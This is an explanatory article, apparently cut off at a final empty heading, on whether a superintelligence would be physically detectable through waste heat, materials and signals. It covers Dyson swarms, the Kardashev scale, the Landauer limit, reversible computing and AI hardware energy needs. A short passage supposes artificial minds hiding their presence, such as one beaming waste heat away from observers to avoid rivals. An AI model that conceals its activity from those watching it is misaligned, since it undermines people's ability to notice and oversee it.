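# Why a superintelligent system might leave observable effects on its environment

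## The argument that a superintelligence would be noticeable

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, whose abilities far exceed those of any human. Some researchers argue that an observer with suitable instruments would notice one, perhaps even from another star, because it would be a physical object. It would need materials, draw power and give off heat, and its parts would have to exchange signals.

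The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he described an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the current term, applies it to any intellect that does much better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Both definitions cover only performance, not size, power supply or location, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence would be noticeable has to add further assumptions.

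Every working computer has a footprint, which is the physical change it makes in its surroundings, whether or not anyone can observe it. A technosignature is a footprint that a distant observer could detect and distinguish from natural causes. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, credit the astronomer Jill Tarter with coining the word in 2007. It covers traces that nobody meant as a message and traces that outlast their makers. Much of the thinking about such traces comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), where astronomers have worked since about 1960 on how to find machines that other minds have built. They reason from an odd observation back to a possible machine. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) presumes that some physical technology lies behind any technosignature. It does not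 follow that every technology produces a technosignature.

### Having an effect, detecting it, recognising it

Three claims are easy to conflate, but each requires more than the one before: that a machine changes its surroundings, that an instrument could register the change, and that someone could tell a machine was responsible.

Suppose a server that draws 500 watts runs day and night in the cellar of a house. Almost all of that power becomes heat, so the cellar warms until heat escapes through the walls and floor at the same rate. Whether anyone can detect this effect depends on where they are and what instruments they have. A person on the cellar stairs needs only a thermometer. A neighbour with a thermal camera might see a slightly warm strip of wall, or nothing if the cellar is deep. Identifying the source as a computer is harder still, because 500 watts is about the body heat of five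 people at rest, and a boiler could warm the same strip of wall. The neighbour would need another clue, such as the whine of fans or an electricity meter that runs as fast at three in the morning as at noon. The electricity company might suspect a server from the meter readings without detecting its heat.

Sheikh (2019), in *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches*, makes a similar separation in a scheme for comparing searches. The axes include detectability (the strength of a signal against the background), ambiguity (the risk of mistaking it for something natural), and inevitability (the share of technological civilisations that would produce it). Waste heat from a giant structure does well on detectability but badly on ambiguity, because dust around a star also absorbs light and glows similarly in the infrared. Very narrow-band radio emission is nearly unambiguous because it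 has no known natural source, but it does less well on inevitability because a civilisation has to choose to transmit it.

An artefact can be recognised without being understood. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (DeMarines, 2026) gives the example of a flint that archaeologists can identify as worked long after all knowledge of its maker and purpose has gone. A superintelligence with incomprehensible aims could be recognisable in the same way. But archaeologists recognise the flint by a structure that natural processes do not produce, and heat carries very little structure. Sheikh accordingly rates waste heat as extremely poor in information: observers would learn little more from a distant detection than that an artificial object exists.

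An observer can also mistake a natural phenomenon for technology. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) warn against an "aliens of the gaps" approach, which treats any unexplained observation as evidence of technology. They recommend ruling out natural explanations one by one but concede that the process may never end.

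### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computing uses free energy (energy in a form that can do work, such as sunlight or electricity) and releases it as waste heat.
2. A superintelligence would be a large system with a large power supply.
3. Its materials must come from somewhere, and removing them changes the place they came from.
4. Its parts must communicate, and some of the signal escapes.
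5. These effects reach an observer and stand out from nature.
6. The system does not hide the effects or postpone the activity that causes them.

Premise 1 rests almost entirely on physics. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) notes that essentially all the energy used for transport, metabolism and computation on Earth becomes waste heat, because so little of this work stores energy. A machine could in principle turn some of its energy supply into matter, or emit it as neutrinos or gravitational waves, but these forms of energy have low entropy, so waste heat would still have to carry away the rest of the entropy. The minimum heat a given computation must release is a separate question that depends on the Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing one bit.

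Premises 3 and 4, on materials and signals, each rest partly on physics and partly on a guess about engineering. A machine's matter has to come from somewhere, but the amount taken depends on the machine's size. Separate parts of one system have to exchange signals, but physics does not fix how much of the signal leaks. Earth, for example, is leaking less radio into space than it used to, although nobody set out to conceal the planet. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (Voros, 2014) describes how powerful analogue broadcasts, aimed at the horizon and so out into space, have given way to weak digital beams that satellites point at the ground.

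Premise 5 depends on how radiation spreads, on the observer's instruments, and on what else is in view. A warm machine on a warm planet is hard to detect. Wright and colleagues note that ordinary life is not directly detectable by its heat on a planetary scale, because bare ground would have absorbed and re-emitted the same sunlight. A solar-powered computer covering a patch of desert would likewise add heat only to the extent that it absorbed more light than the sand did.

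The remaining premises, about size and concealment, are mostly guesses about goals. Wright and colleagues support the premise about size with a biological argument. They argue that living things multiply until something checks them, and that intelligence is the ability to get around such checks by applying energy, which they call a "physicist's definition" of intelligence. They think a species that meets this definition and can travel in space would eventually run short only of energy. They say a search for heat cannot find beings with small energy supplies, but they do not claim that such beings are unintelligent. Their search needs very few assumptions (conservation of energy, thermodynamics, no travel much faster than light), but only because the target is already described as having a very large energy supply, so a machine could meet Good's definition without meeting theirs.

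Two papers directly challenge premise 6. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) proposes that artificial intelligences already dominate space but are diffuse and distributed, and that they avoid producing detectable signs because doing so would be a poor use of resources. The total system would then be enormous but inconspicuous. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) examines the possibility that civilisations lie dormant to save their resources for later, and notes that almost any number of them could remain unseen in the outskirts of the galaxy if they used almost no energy. But it adds that a dormant civilisation trying to preserve mass and energy would have reason to carry out engineering on a very visible scale, so dormancy alone does not imply that a civilisation would be hard to detect.

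Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, consider two opposite motives for a vast artificial mind that draws its power from the surroundings of a giant black hole. The mind might try to avoid rivals by beaming its waste heat away from likely observers, at some loss of efficiency, or it might broadcast its presence to frighten them off. An astronomer would see quite different things in the two cases, even though the available energy is the same.

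Wright and colleagues argue that a motive such as an aversion to expansion might explain why one civilisation stayed quiet for one period, but that it can explain a silent galaxy only if it holds for every civilisation throughout its history. They call neglecting this point the "monocultural fallacy". Their argument works against claims about a whole population, but not against the claim that a single superintelligence could stay small or hidden, which requires only one set of goals. Sheikh makes a related concession about giant structures. Thermodynamics guarantees that such a structure would give off heat, but the guarantee is less useful because it is uncertain whether anyone would build one.

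### Heat, distance and the Kardashev scale

Energy never disappears, so in the long run a machine must release as much as it takes in, apart from what it stores. Entropy is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread among microscopic motions, and total entropy never falls. A computer takes in low-entropy energy and releases it with higher entropy, usually as heat. It can run on that heat only if it has somewhere colder to send it.

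In empty space a machine has no air or water to carry heat away and must radiate it. For an ideal black surface the power leaving each square metre is

P/A = σT⁴,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The wavelength at which the radiation peaks is 2,898 micrometres divided by T. A surface at 300 K, a warm room, therefore emits about 460 watts per square metre, with a peak near 10 micrometres in the infrared. At 600 K it emits sixteen times as much, with a peak near 5. A designer who wants a cooler radiator must make it bigger, and the same total power then leaves at a longer wavelength.

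Radiation thins out with distance. If a source emits power L equally in all directions, the power crossing each square metre at distance d is L/(4πd²), so an observer twice as far away receives a quarter as much. If all the heat from the cellar server escaped into space at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, about one photon would cross each square metre every 25,000 years at the distance of the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away.

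Astronomers commonly classify hypothetical civilisations by the power they use, on a scale that the astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev introduced in 1964. In its usual modern form, as given by Voros, a Type I civilisation uses the power available on a planet (about 10¹⁶ watts), Type II the output of a star (about 10²⁶ watts), and Type III that of a galaxy (about 10³⁶ watts). Carl Sagan later added decimal steps, each a tenfold increase in power, giving the formula K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10, where K is the civilisation's type and P is its power in watts. The values in the last column below come from applying the inverse-square law to each power, ignoring any absorption on the way.

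| System | Power (W) | K | Power per square metre at 4.2 light-years (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in the cellar | 500 | −0.3 | 3 × 10⁻³² |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 10⁹ | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Humanity, order of magnitude | 10¹³ | 0.7 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Type II | 10²⁶ | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Type III | 10³⁶ | 3 | not applicable (spread over a galaxy) |

The scale ranks power and nothing else. To treat a higher type as a higher intelligence is to assume premise 2.

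A planet also limits how much energy its inhabitants can use. Humanity's energy supply had doubled in the previous 30 years, and Wright and colleagues calculate that if it kept growing at that rate, in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight striking Earth. If the energy came from sources other than the Sun, the planet would warm by about 50 K and become essentially uninhabitable. Growth beyond that point would have to take place in space.

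### Dyson's proposal

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson used the solar system as a model to ask what growth in population and industry would look like from outside. He estimated that at 1 per cent a year, both would expand by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years, a short time in the life of a star. Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, which he estimated was enough for a habitat and the machinery to use the sunlight falling on it. He concluded that astronomers should look for dark objects about the size of Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 K, that radiate as much power as the stars inside them but at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres.

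The radiation law confirms the temperature. Sunlight at twice Earth's distance from the Sun delivers about 336 watts per square metre. A black surface that emits the same amount from its outer side settles at about 277 K, and its emission peaks near 10.4 micrometres.

People soon pictured Dyson's proposed structure as a solid ball. Answering letters about the paper, Dyson called a rigid shell "mechanically impossible" and said he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits (Wright 2020). This is now called a Dyson swarm, though the older term "Dyson sphere" persists. Dyson added that the infrared emission did not depend on how or why anyone built the swarm, and that detecting such emission would not by itself establish the presence of intelligence. He later told OpenMind that the first infrared survey of the whole sky found about a million sources, which he explained as young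 stars in clouds of dust.

Dyson's 1960 paper describes a swarm built as a place to live and does not mention computers. It attributes the construction to "Malthusian pressures", the tendency of a population to grow up to the limit of its resources. Other writers have proposed using such structures for computing instead. Wright cites Robert Bradbury's "Matrioshka brains", nested Dyson spheres that would devote a star's light to calculation, and Curtis and colleagues connect Dyson's structures to Good's self-improving machine. The physics of the heat is the same for computing as for habitation, but the Malthusian reason for expecting growth does not carry over, since a machine need not reproduce as a population does, and how much energy it sought would depend on its goals.

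Dyson moved away from predicting behaviour. In a 1966 paper he set out rules for a search, which Voros summarises as looking for the biggest artificial activities that the laws of physics permit, assuming only technology that present-day people can understand, and ignoring cost. Dyson did not need to consider motives because he was interested in the most conspicuous civilisation in perhaps a million, not the average one. He also asked, in a passage that Wright quotes, that nobody call an object artificial unless it looked abnormal in at least two independent kinds of observation.

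This is a sensible rule for planning a search, since one success is enough. It gives much less support to the claim that any particular superintelligence would be noticeable, because that system might be among the other 999,999. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) objects that considering only familiar technology limits the search to civilisations at roughly the human level of development. This objection is serious for a machine that can out-design every human engineer, and it weakens any detailed picture of Jupiter's mass in orbit as collectors and radiators. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that the machine would give off heat, since conservation of energy and the growth of entropy apply to the machine whether or not anyone understands its design.

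## Why computing gives off heat

Conservation of energy does not determine how much energy a given computation must consume. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, partly answered this question in 1961 by proposing a minimum amount of heat that erasing a bit must release, now called the Landauer limit. Present chips release millions of times more heat than this per operation, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasure.

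### From two states to one

A one-bit memory needs two stable physical states. For example, a bead can rest in either of two wells separated by a barrier, with the left well representing 0 and the right well representing 1. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 by a procedure that works whichever well the bead starts in. Afterwards, the bead's position no longer shows which well it started in.

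A system with N equally likely states has entropy k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Before the reset the bead is equally likely to be in either well, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2. After the reset only one state is possible and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory has lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q/T must be at least k ln 2, or

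Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Ordinary logic also erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. Most processors discard many bits this way in every clock cycle, as many as one per gate, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016).

Erasing one bit at 300 K, about room temperature, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 10 K, Garrett (2026) calculates in *Slysh haloes*, the minimum is 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt of power can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second at 300 K and 1.0 × 10²² at 10 K, thirty times as many.

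Refrigerating a computer in a warm room does not achieve this saving. Moving heat Q from 10 K up to 300 K takes work of at least Q × (300 − 10)/10, or 29Q, and that work also ends up as heat in the room. The total is at least 30Q, as much as the same erasure would have released at 300 K. The saving is available only to a machine whose surroundings are already cold, as they are far from a star.

The limit applies to averages over many erasures. Random collisions with water or air molecules sometimes push the bead the right way for nothing, and Dillenschneider and Lutz (2008), in *Memory erasure in small systems*, showed that a single complete erasure can release less than kT ln 2. An unreliable procedure also has a lower limit. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum average heat is

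kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which is only 0.19 kT at an 80 per cent success rate, because the final state is still partly random. The shape of the memory matters too. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews an experiment with two unequal wells in which erasure took less work than kT ln 2. A bead has more possible positions in a wide well than in a narrow one, so a reset that leaves it in the wide well reduces the memory's entropy by less than k ln 2. In all of these cases the entropy of memory and surroundings together still does not fall.

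A thought experiment gives an independent reason to expect the limit. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny "demon" that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a trapdoor so that fast ones collect on one side. This would create a temperature difference that could drive an engine, apparently without using any energy. But the demon has to record what it sees, and its memory is finite. Charles Bennett and, independently, Oliver Penrose argued that resetting this memory releases at least as much heat as the engine gains in work. If erasure released no heat, a machine could run on the warmth of a room. This argument assumes the second law of thermodynamics, so it is unlikely to persuade somebody who doubts that the law holds for such devices. Some physicists and philosophers did doubt it, and *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer,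 2014) cites the continuing controversy as a reason for doing experiments.

### Tests on single bits

For half a century the heat was too small to measure. Experimenters eventually found a way to determine it without a calorimeter. If they record a particle's path and know the force on it at every moment, they can calculate the work they have done on it and the heat it has released.

A group in Lyon published the first such test in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment, which used a silica bead 2 micrometres across, in water, as the memory. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart, so that the bead effectively sat in a double well. With the laser bright, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop over it unaided.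 To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier was 2.2 kT high, then moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead into the chosen well. They then stopped the cell and raised the barrier again.

They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. Slower erasures released less heat, roughly in line with the formula

Q = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where τ is how long the drag lasted and B depends on the apparatus. When they let the data determine the first term as well, the heat for an infinitely slow erasure came out at 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. Each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT, however, and at least one run in twenty left the bead in the wrong well, so they averaged over successful runs only. They also measured only the heat due to the drag and used simulations to estimate that the remaining contributions came to about 10 per cent of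 the limit. The result agrees with Landauer but does not test him very sharply.

Jun and colleagues had much better control. They followed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across with a camera, and every 10 milliseconds a computer applied the voltage that would push the particle as a double well would have at that position. The barrier was 13 kT high, enough to prevent accidental hops, and erasure was complete. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They then raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but without tilting the wells towards one side, so the particle could finish in either. This left two possible states, as there had been before the cycle, and the work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This comparison is the best evidence that the work goes into merging two states into one, since moving the barrier by itself took almost none.

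Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, obtained the most precise figure with a different kind of memory, a microscopic strip of springy silicon, called a cantilever, that bends one way for 0 and the other for 1. All 2,000 of their slow erasures ended in the correct state, and the fitted limit was 0.695 ± 0.012 kT. An erasure lasting about 100 milliseconds used only 10 per cent more energy than the limit, whereas the bead had needed about 30 seconds to approach it. Other groups have reached the limit with nanomagnets, an electrical circuit and a trapped ion, so it does not depend on one kind of device.

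Faster erasure takes more work and fails more often. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) erased a similar cantilever memory in as little as about one oscillation, roughly a millisecond. At that speed heat has no time to escape to the surrounding air, so even in an ideal case the memory's temperature doubles and the minimum work rises from 0.693 kT to about 1 kT. With a simple procedure, more than a tenth of fast erasures failed. The researchers then trained a neural network to find better procedures, which kept failures between about 0.1 and 1 per cent and used much less work. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) reports the same warming in a cantilever in a light vacuum, where heat escapes even more slowly.

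All these figures exclude the energy used by the apparatus. A laser beam of 15 milliwatts, the dim setting in the Lyon experiment, carries 0.6 joules in 40 seconds, about 2 × 10²⁰ times the heat being studied. The experiments establish a minimum for the memory alone, and nobody has built a whole computer that comes near that minimum.

### How far present chips are from the limit

Makers of AI chips usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The energy per operation depends heavily on how many bits those numbers have. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers in the simplest way takes about sixteen times as much circuitry as multiplying two 4-bit numbers, so a figure for energy per operation means little without the number of bits.

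NVIDIA's Rubin, a 2026 chip, is designed to perform 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. That is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. The article's comparison with Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 chip, implies about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation for the older chip. NVIDIA's figures for a complete 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips work out to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, more than for the chip alone because the site also powers other equipment. All these figures assume the manufacturer's peak speeds, and real programs usually run slower.

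| What is counted | Energy (J) | Multiple of the limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 10 K | 9.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1/30 |
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| 4-bit operation, estimated best for conventional chips | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 70,000 |
| 4-bit operation, Rubin (2026) | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 13 million |
| 4-bit operation, Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 30 million |
| 16-bit operation, Rubin | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 160 million |
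| 16-bit operation, H100 (2022) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 240 million |

Going from the H100's 16-bit operations to Rubin's 4-bit operations cuts the energy per operation about twentyfold. At equal precision, the reduction is only a factor of about 1.6. Most of the apparent progress comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which AI programs tolerate well.

The right-hand column compares the heat from a whole operation with the limit for erasing one bit, but one operation involves many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a highly optimised chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation. If Rubin switched that many, and each switch erased one bit, its heat per erased bit would be between about 4,000 and 400,000 times the limit.

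Some of the remaining gap comes from the need for reliability. The bead in Lyon took 3,000 seconds to hop a barrier of 8 kT, which is long enough for a short experiment. But if each of the H100's 80 billion transistors flipped by accident that often, about 27 million would flip every second. Ho and colleagues therefore expect a reliable transistor to need ten to a hundred times the minimum energy.

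Wires account for much of the rest. To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Charging one millimetre of it to 0.7 volts takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, more than an entire 4-bit operation takes on Rubin.

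Ho and colleagues modeled both transistors and wires, and estimated that conventional chips can reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. Rubin is about 170 times less efficient than this. Efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the ceiling in about 20 years, while still using far more energy than the Landauer limit. But the estimate assumes that a chip loses the energy in its wires and transistors as heat at every switch, and a different design could recover some of it.

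### Computing without erasing

Bennett, who worked with Landauer at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out its logic without erasing anything. In reversible computing, every step can be run backwards, because its outputs always determine its inputs. One reversible gate has three inputs, a, b and c. It passes a and b through unchanged and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts as 0, it ends as "a AND b", and applying the gate a second time restores it to 0.

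Long calculations made of reversible gates fill the memory with intermediate results, and erasing those would give off heat. Bennett's solution was to run the program forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards. The backward run returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing any. This method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results at once.

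In Jun and colleagues' experiment, a control cycle that merged no states needed almost no work, which supports the principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test closer to electronics, in which experimenters moved charge across a resistor without losing information and released much less heat than kT ln 2.

A reversible program on ordinary hardware would save very little, because the hardware wastes energy for other reasons. When a chip connects a wire abruptly to its power supply, the sudden rush of current loses ½CV² as heat in the wire's resistance R, however small R is. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t much longer than RC (the time the wire naturally takes to charge), the current is only CV/t. The heat is current squared times resistance times time, or

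(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t.

When a circuit charges its wires by raising the voltage gradually, doubling the ramp time halves the heat. Lowering the voltage just as gradually returns most of the charge to the supply for reuse. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. It needs reversible logic to work well, because a circuit can withdraw the charge smoothly only if it still holds a record of which wires are charged.

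Using more chips and switching them more slowly can lower the power without lowering the total speed. At half the clock rate, a chip loses half as much energy per operation and performs half as many operations a second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, a founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips together match the original speed using half the power. In the ideal case, a hundred chips at a hundredth of the speed would need a hundredth of the power. Leakage limits these savings, because transistors leak a little current even when idle, and a chip that runs slowly enough loses more energy to leakage than it saves on switching.

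Vaire has built the most advanced prototype so far. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that initial tests of its components suggested they could halve electricity use for many computations, though nobody outside the company had verified this. *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* (Science News) reports that in August 2025 the company tested a complete chip, Ice River, which used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, called it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on one piece of silicon. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple, using adders and shift registers (circuits that move bits along a line). Outside engineers told Science News that the work was promising but that a commercial product was a long way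 off. The 30 per cent saving is evidence that engineers can recover charge, but the regular chip's energy use was millions of times the Landauer limit, so the saving does not show that a practical computer can operate below that limit.

Even an ideal reversible computer would have to release some heat because of errors. Thermal motion occasionally flips a bit. To correct the error, a circuit has to identify which bit flipped, and its record of this is new, random information. Running the program backwards will not remove the record, because the machine did not calculate it from anything it holds. Keeping the record uses up memory, and erasing it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each random bit.

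Finite memory creates a similar problem for results and for data from outside. Each answer the machine keeps uses up blank memory. When none remains, the machine must stop, obtain more, or erase something. It could postpone this by keeping few answers, and a machine that erased one bit for every million reversible steps would have a Landauer minimum heat per step a million times smaller than one that erased a bit at every step. Storing little is easier for some intelligent tasks than for others. Searching a huge number of possibilities for one answer leaves little to keep, while monitoring the world brings in new data all the time.

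Reversible computing therefore reduces the energy a computer uses, but premise 1 still holds, because a working computer with errors and a limited memory still turns free energy into waste heat. Reversible computing does make the amount of heat harder to infer from the amount of thinking. An observer who knew how many logical steps a superintelligence performed each second could not calculate a useful minimum for its power consumption without also knowing how often it erased information and how slowly its parts ran.

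### The limit on speed

The Landauer limit is often discussed together with the Margolus–Levitin theorem of 1998, which limits the speed of computing. A system whose average energy is E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). Successive states are distinguishable if a perfect measurement could always tell them apart.

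The energy in this formula is energy that the system holds, and changing state does not use it up. One joule permits up to 6 × 10³³ changes a second for as long as the system holds it. The formula does not involve temperature or heat. The Landauer limit concerns energy that leaves the system when it erases information. If a machine holding one joule somehow ran at the maximum speed and erased one bit with every change at 300 K, it would have to release 1.7 × 10¹³ watts, roughly the power consumption of humanity. If it ran at the same speed but erased nothing, the Landauer limit would not require it to release any heat. According to Garrett, the Margolus–Levitin limit matters to a designer who wants to do things quickly, and the Landauer limit matters to one who wants to do as many irreversible operations as possible with a fixed supply of energy.

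### Power in, heat out

The energy a computer uses to compute becomes heat, however advanced the computer is. This makes it different from an engine, which passes some of its energy on as motion. A petrol engine that is 30 per cent efficient delivers 30 per cent of its fuel's energy to the wheels and loses 70 per cent as heat, so a more efficient engine loses less of each litre's energy. A computer's answer is an arrangement of bits, and arranging bits does not carry energy away as turning a wheel does.

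Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, makes the same point about structures around stars, which must radiate away all the energy they receive and not only the part lost to inefficiency. In a steady state, where the machine is not warming up, cooling down or accumulating energy,

power in = heat out + power sent away in other forms.

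The last term covers things like a radio beam or a laser. This term can be very small for a computer that sends out only its answers.

A system that stores energy only delays the heat, because it releases the energy as heat whenever it draws on the store. Garrett notes that chemical storage holds about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) per atom. At that density, the 500-watt server in the cellar would use up about two tonnes of carbon a year if it put all its energy into chemical bonds.

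If the owner replaces the server with one that does ten times as much computing per joule, the new machine draws 50 watts for the same work and the cellar cools. But if the owner gives it ten times as much work, it draws 500 watts and the cellar stays as warm as before. In a reversible machine, too, the heat given off equals the power drawn from outside, because the charge it recycles stays inside the machine.

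The economic model *GATE* (2025) applies this reasoning to estimate a ceiling on the computing that Earth could support. It assumes that computers may use 5 × 10²² joules a year, about 1 per cent of the energy that Earth radiates, and multiplies this by a maximum efficiency of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule to get roughly 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. If chips were a hundred times more efficient than the model allows, the ceiling would rise a hundredfold, but computers running at the new ceiling would still release 5 × 10²² joules of heat a year.

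## Whether a superintelligence would need, or want, a lot of hardware

A superintelligence might be large because it could not think well enough with less hardware, or because it had a use for more. Either would make premise 2 true, that a superintelligence would be a large system with a large power supply. Evidence about whether it would need the hardware comes from brains and present computers, while evidence about whether it would want more comes mostly from mathematical models of agents that pursue goals, which rely on many assumptions about the agent.

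### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence can run on little power, at least in brain tissue. Comparing a brain with a chip requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, which nobody can measure directly. One method is to count the signals passing through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signal a second on average. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith used this method among others in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

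The table converts these rates into power, using the energy per operation of NVIDIA's Rubin chip at its peak speed.

| Operations per second | Power with 4-bit numbers | Power with 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.4 W | 4.5 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 36 W | 450 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.6 kW | 45 kW |
| 10²¹ | 36 MW | 450 MW |

If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, and Rubin is already within a factor of two of that in 4-bit arithmetic.

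A brain's storage may be harder to match than its speed. At one byte per synapse, a brain would need between 100 and 1,000 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so this would take about 350 to 3,500 chips, which draw 0.6 to 6 megawatts at full load. The 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips described earlier could do the arithmetic of two million brains at Carlsmith's middle estimate, but it could hold only about 12 to 115 different ones in fast memory. Copies of a single mind could share most of their storage, so the site could run many more copies than distinct minds.

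By either measure, a human-level machine should fit in one building unless the highest estimates are right. The needs of a superintelligence are harder to estimate because no example exists. A machine that worked exactly as a human brain does but a thousand times faster would complete almost three years of thought each day. It would need 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 50 kilowatts for the arithmetic at the efficiency of the whole site. It is doubtful that speed alone would satisfy Good's definition, since a fast but mediocre mathematician may never find what a great one would. If a better mind took a million times the brain's computing, the same calculation gives 50 megawatts, which a single site could still handle.

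### Training a system and running it

Developers build a modern AI system by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the system performs well on a very large set of examples. Training happens once for each version, but running the system takes computation every time someone uses it.

Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model well behind current ones, show how much energy training can take. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million chip-hours on H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. At that power, the chips alone would use about 22 gigawatt-hours, four thousand times what a human brain uses in 30 years. With 16,000 chips working together, they would draw 11 megawatts for 80 days.

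The finished model has 405 billion parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. At 100 tokens a second, a copy would take nearly 15,000 years to perform as many operations as its training did. The arithmetic for that copy needs only about 57 watts on H100 chips at peak efficiency. But even at one byte each, the parameters fill most of the memory of eight chips, so a copy that doesn't share hardware occupies a server whose chips can draw 5.6 kilowatts. Those chips spend most of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. A server that handles many requests at once can apply each parameter to all of them as it arrives, so an extra copy needs little additional hardware or power.

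A million copies would need between 57 megawatts, if they shared servers perfectly, and 5.6 gigawatts, if each had its own server. The 16,000 training chips could hold 2,000 separate copies as soon as training ended. A developer who needs a huge cluster to create a superintelligence would therefore already own the hardware to run many copies of it, though the developer would not have to run them.

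Premise 2 could therefore be true of a system during training and false afterwards. But in Good's intelligence explosion, a machine that designs its successors would also have to train them and probably run many experiments, so its hardware would be in use for as long as the improvement continued.

### Whether the requirement would shrink

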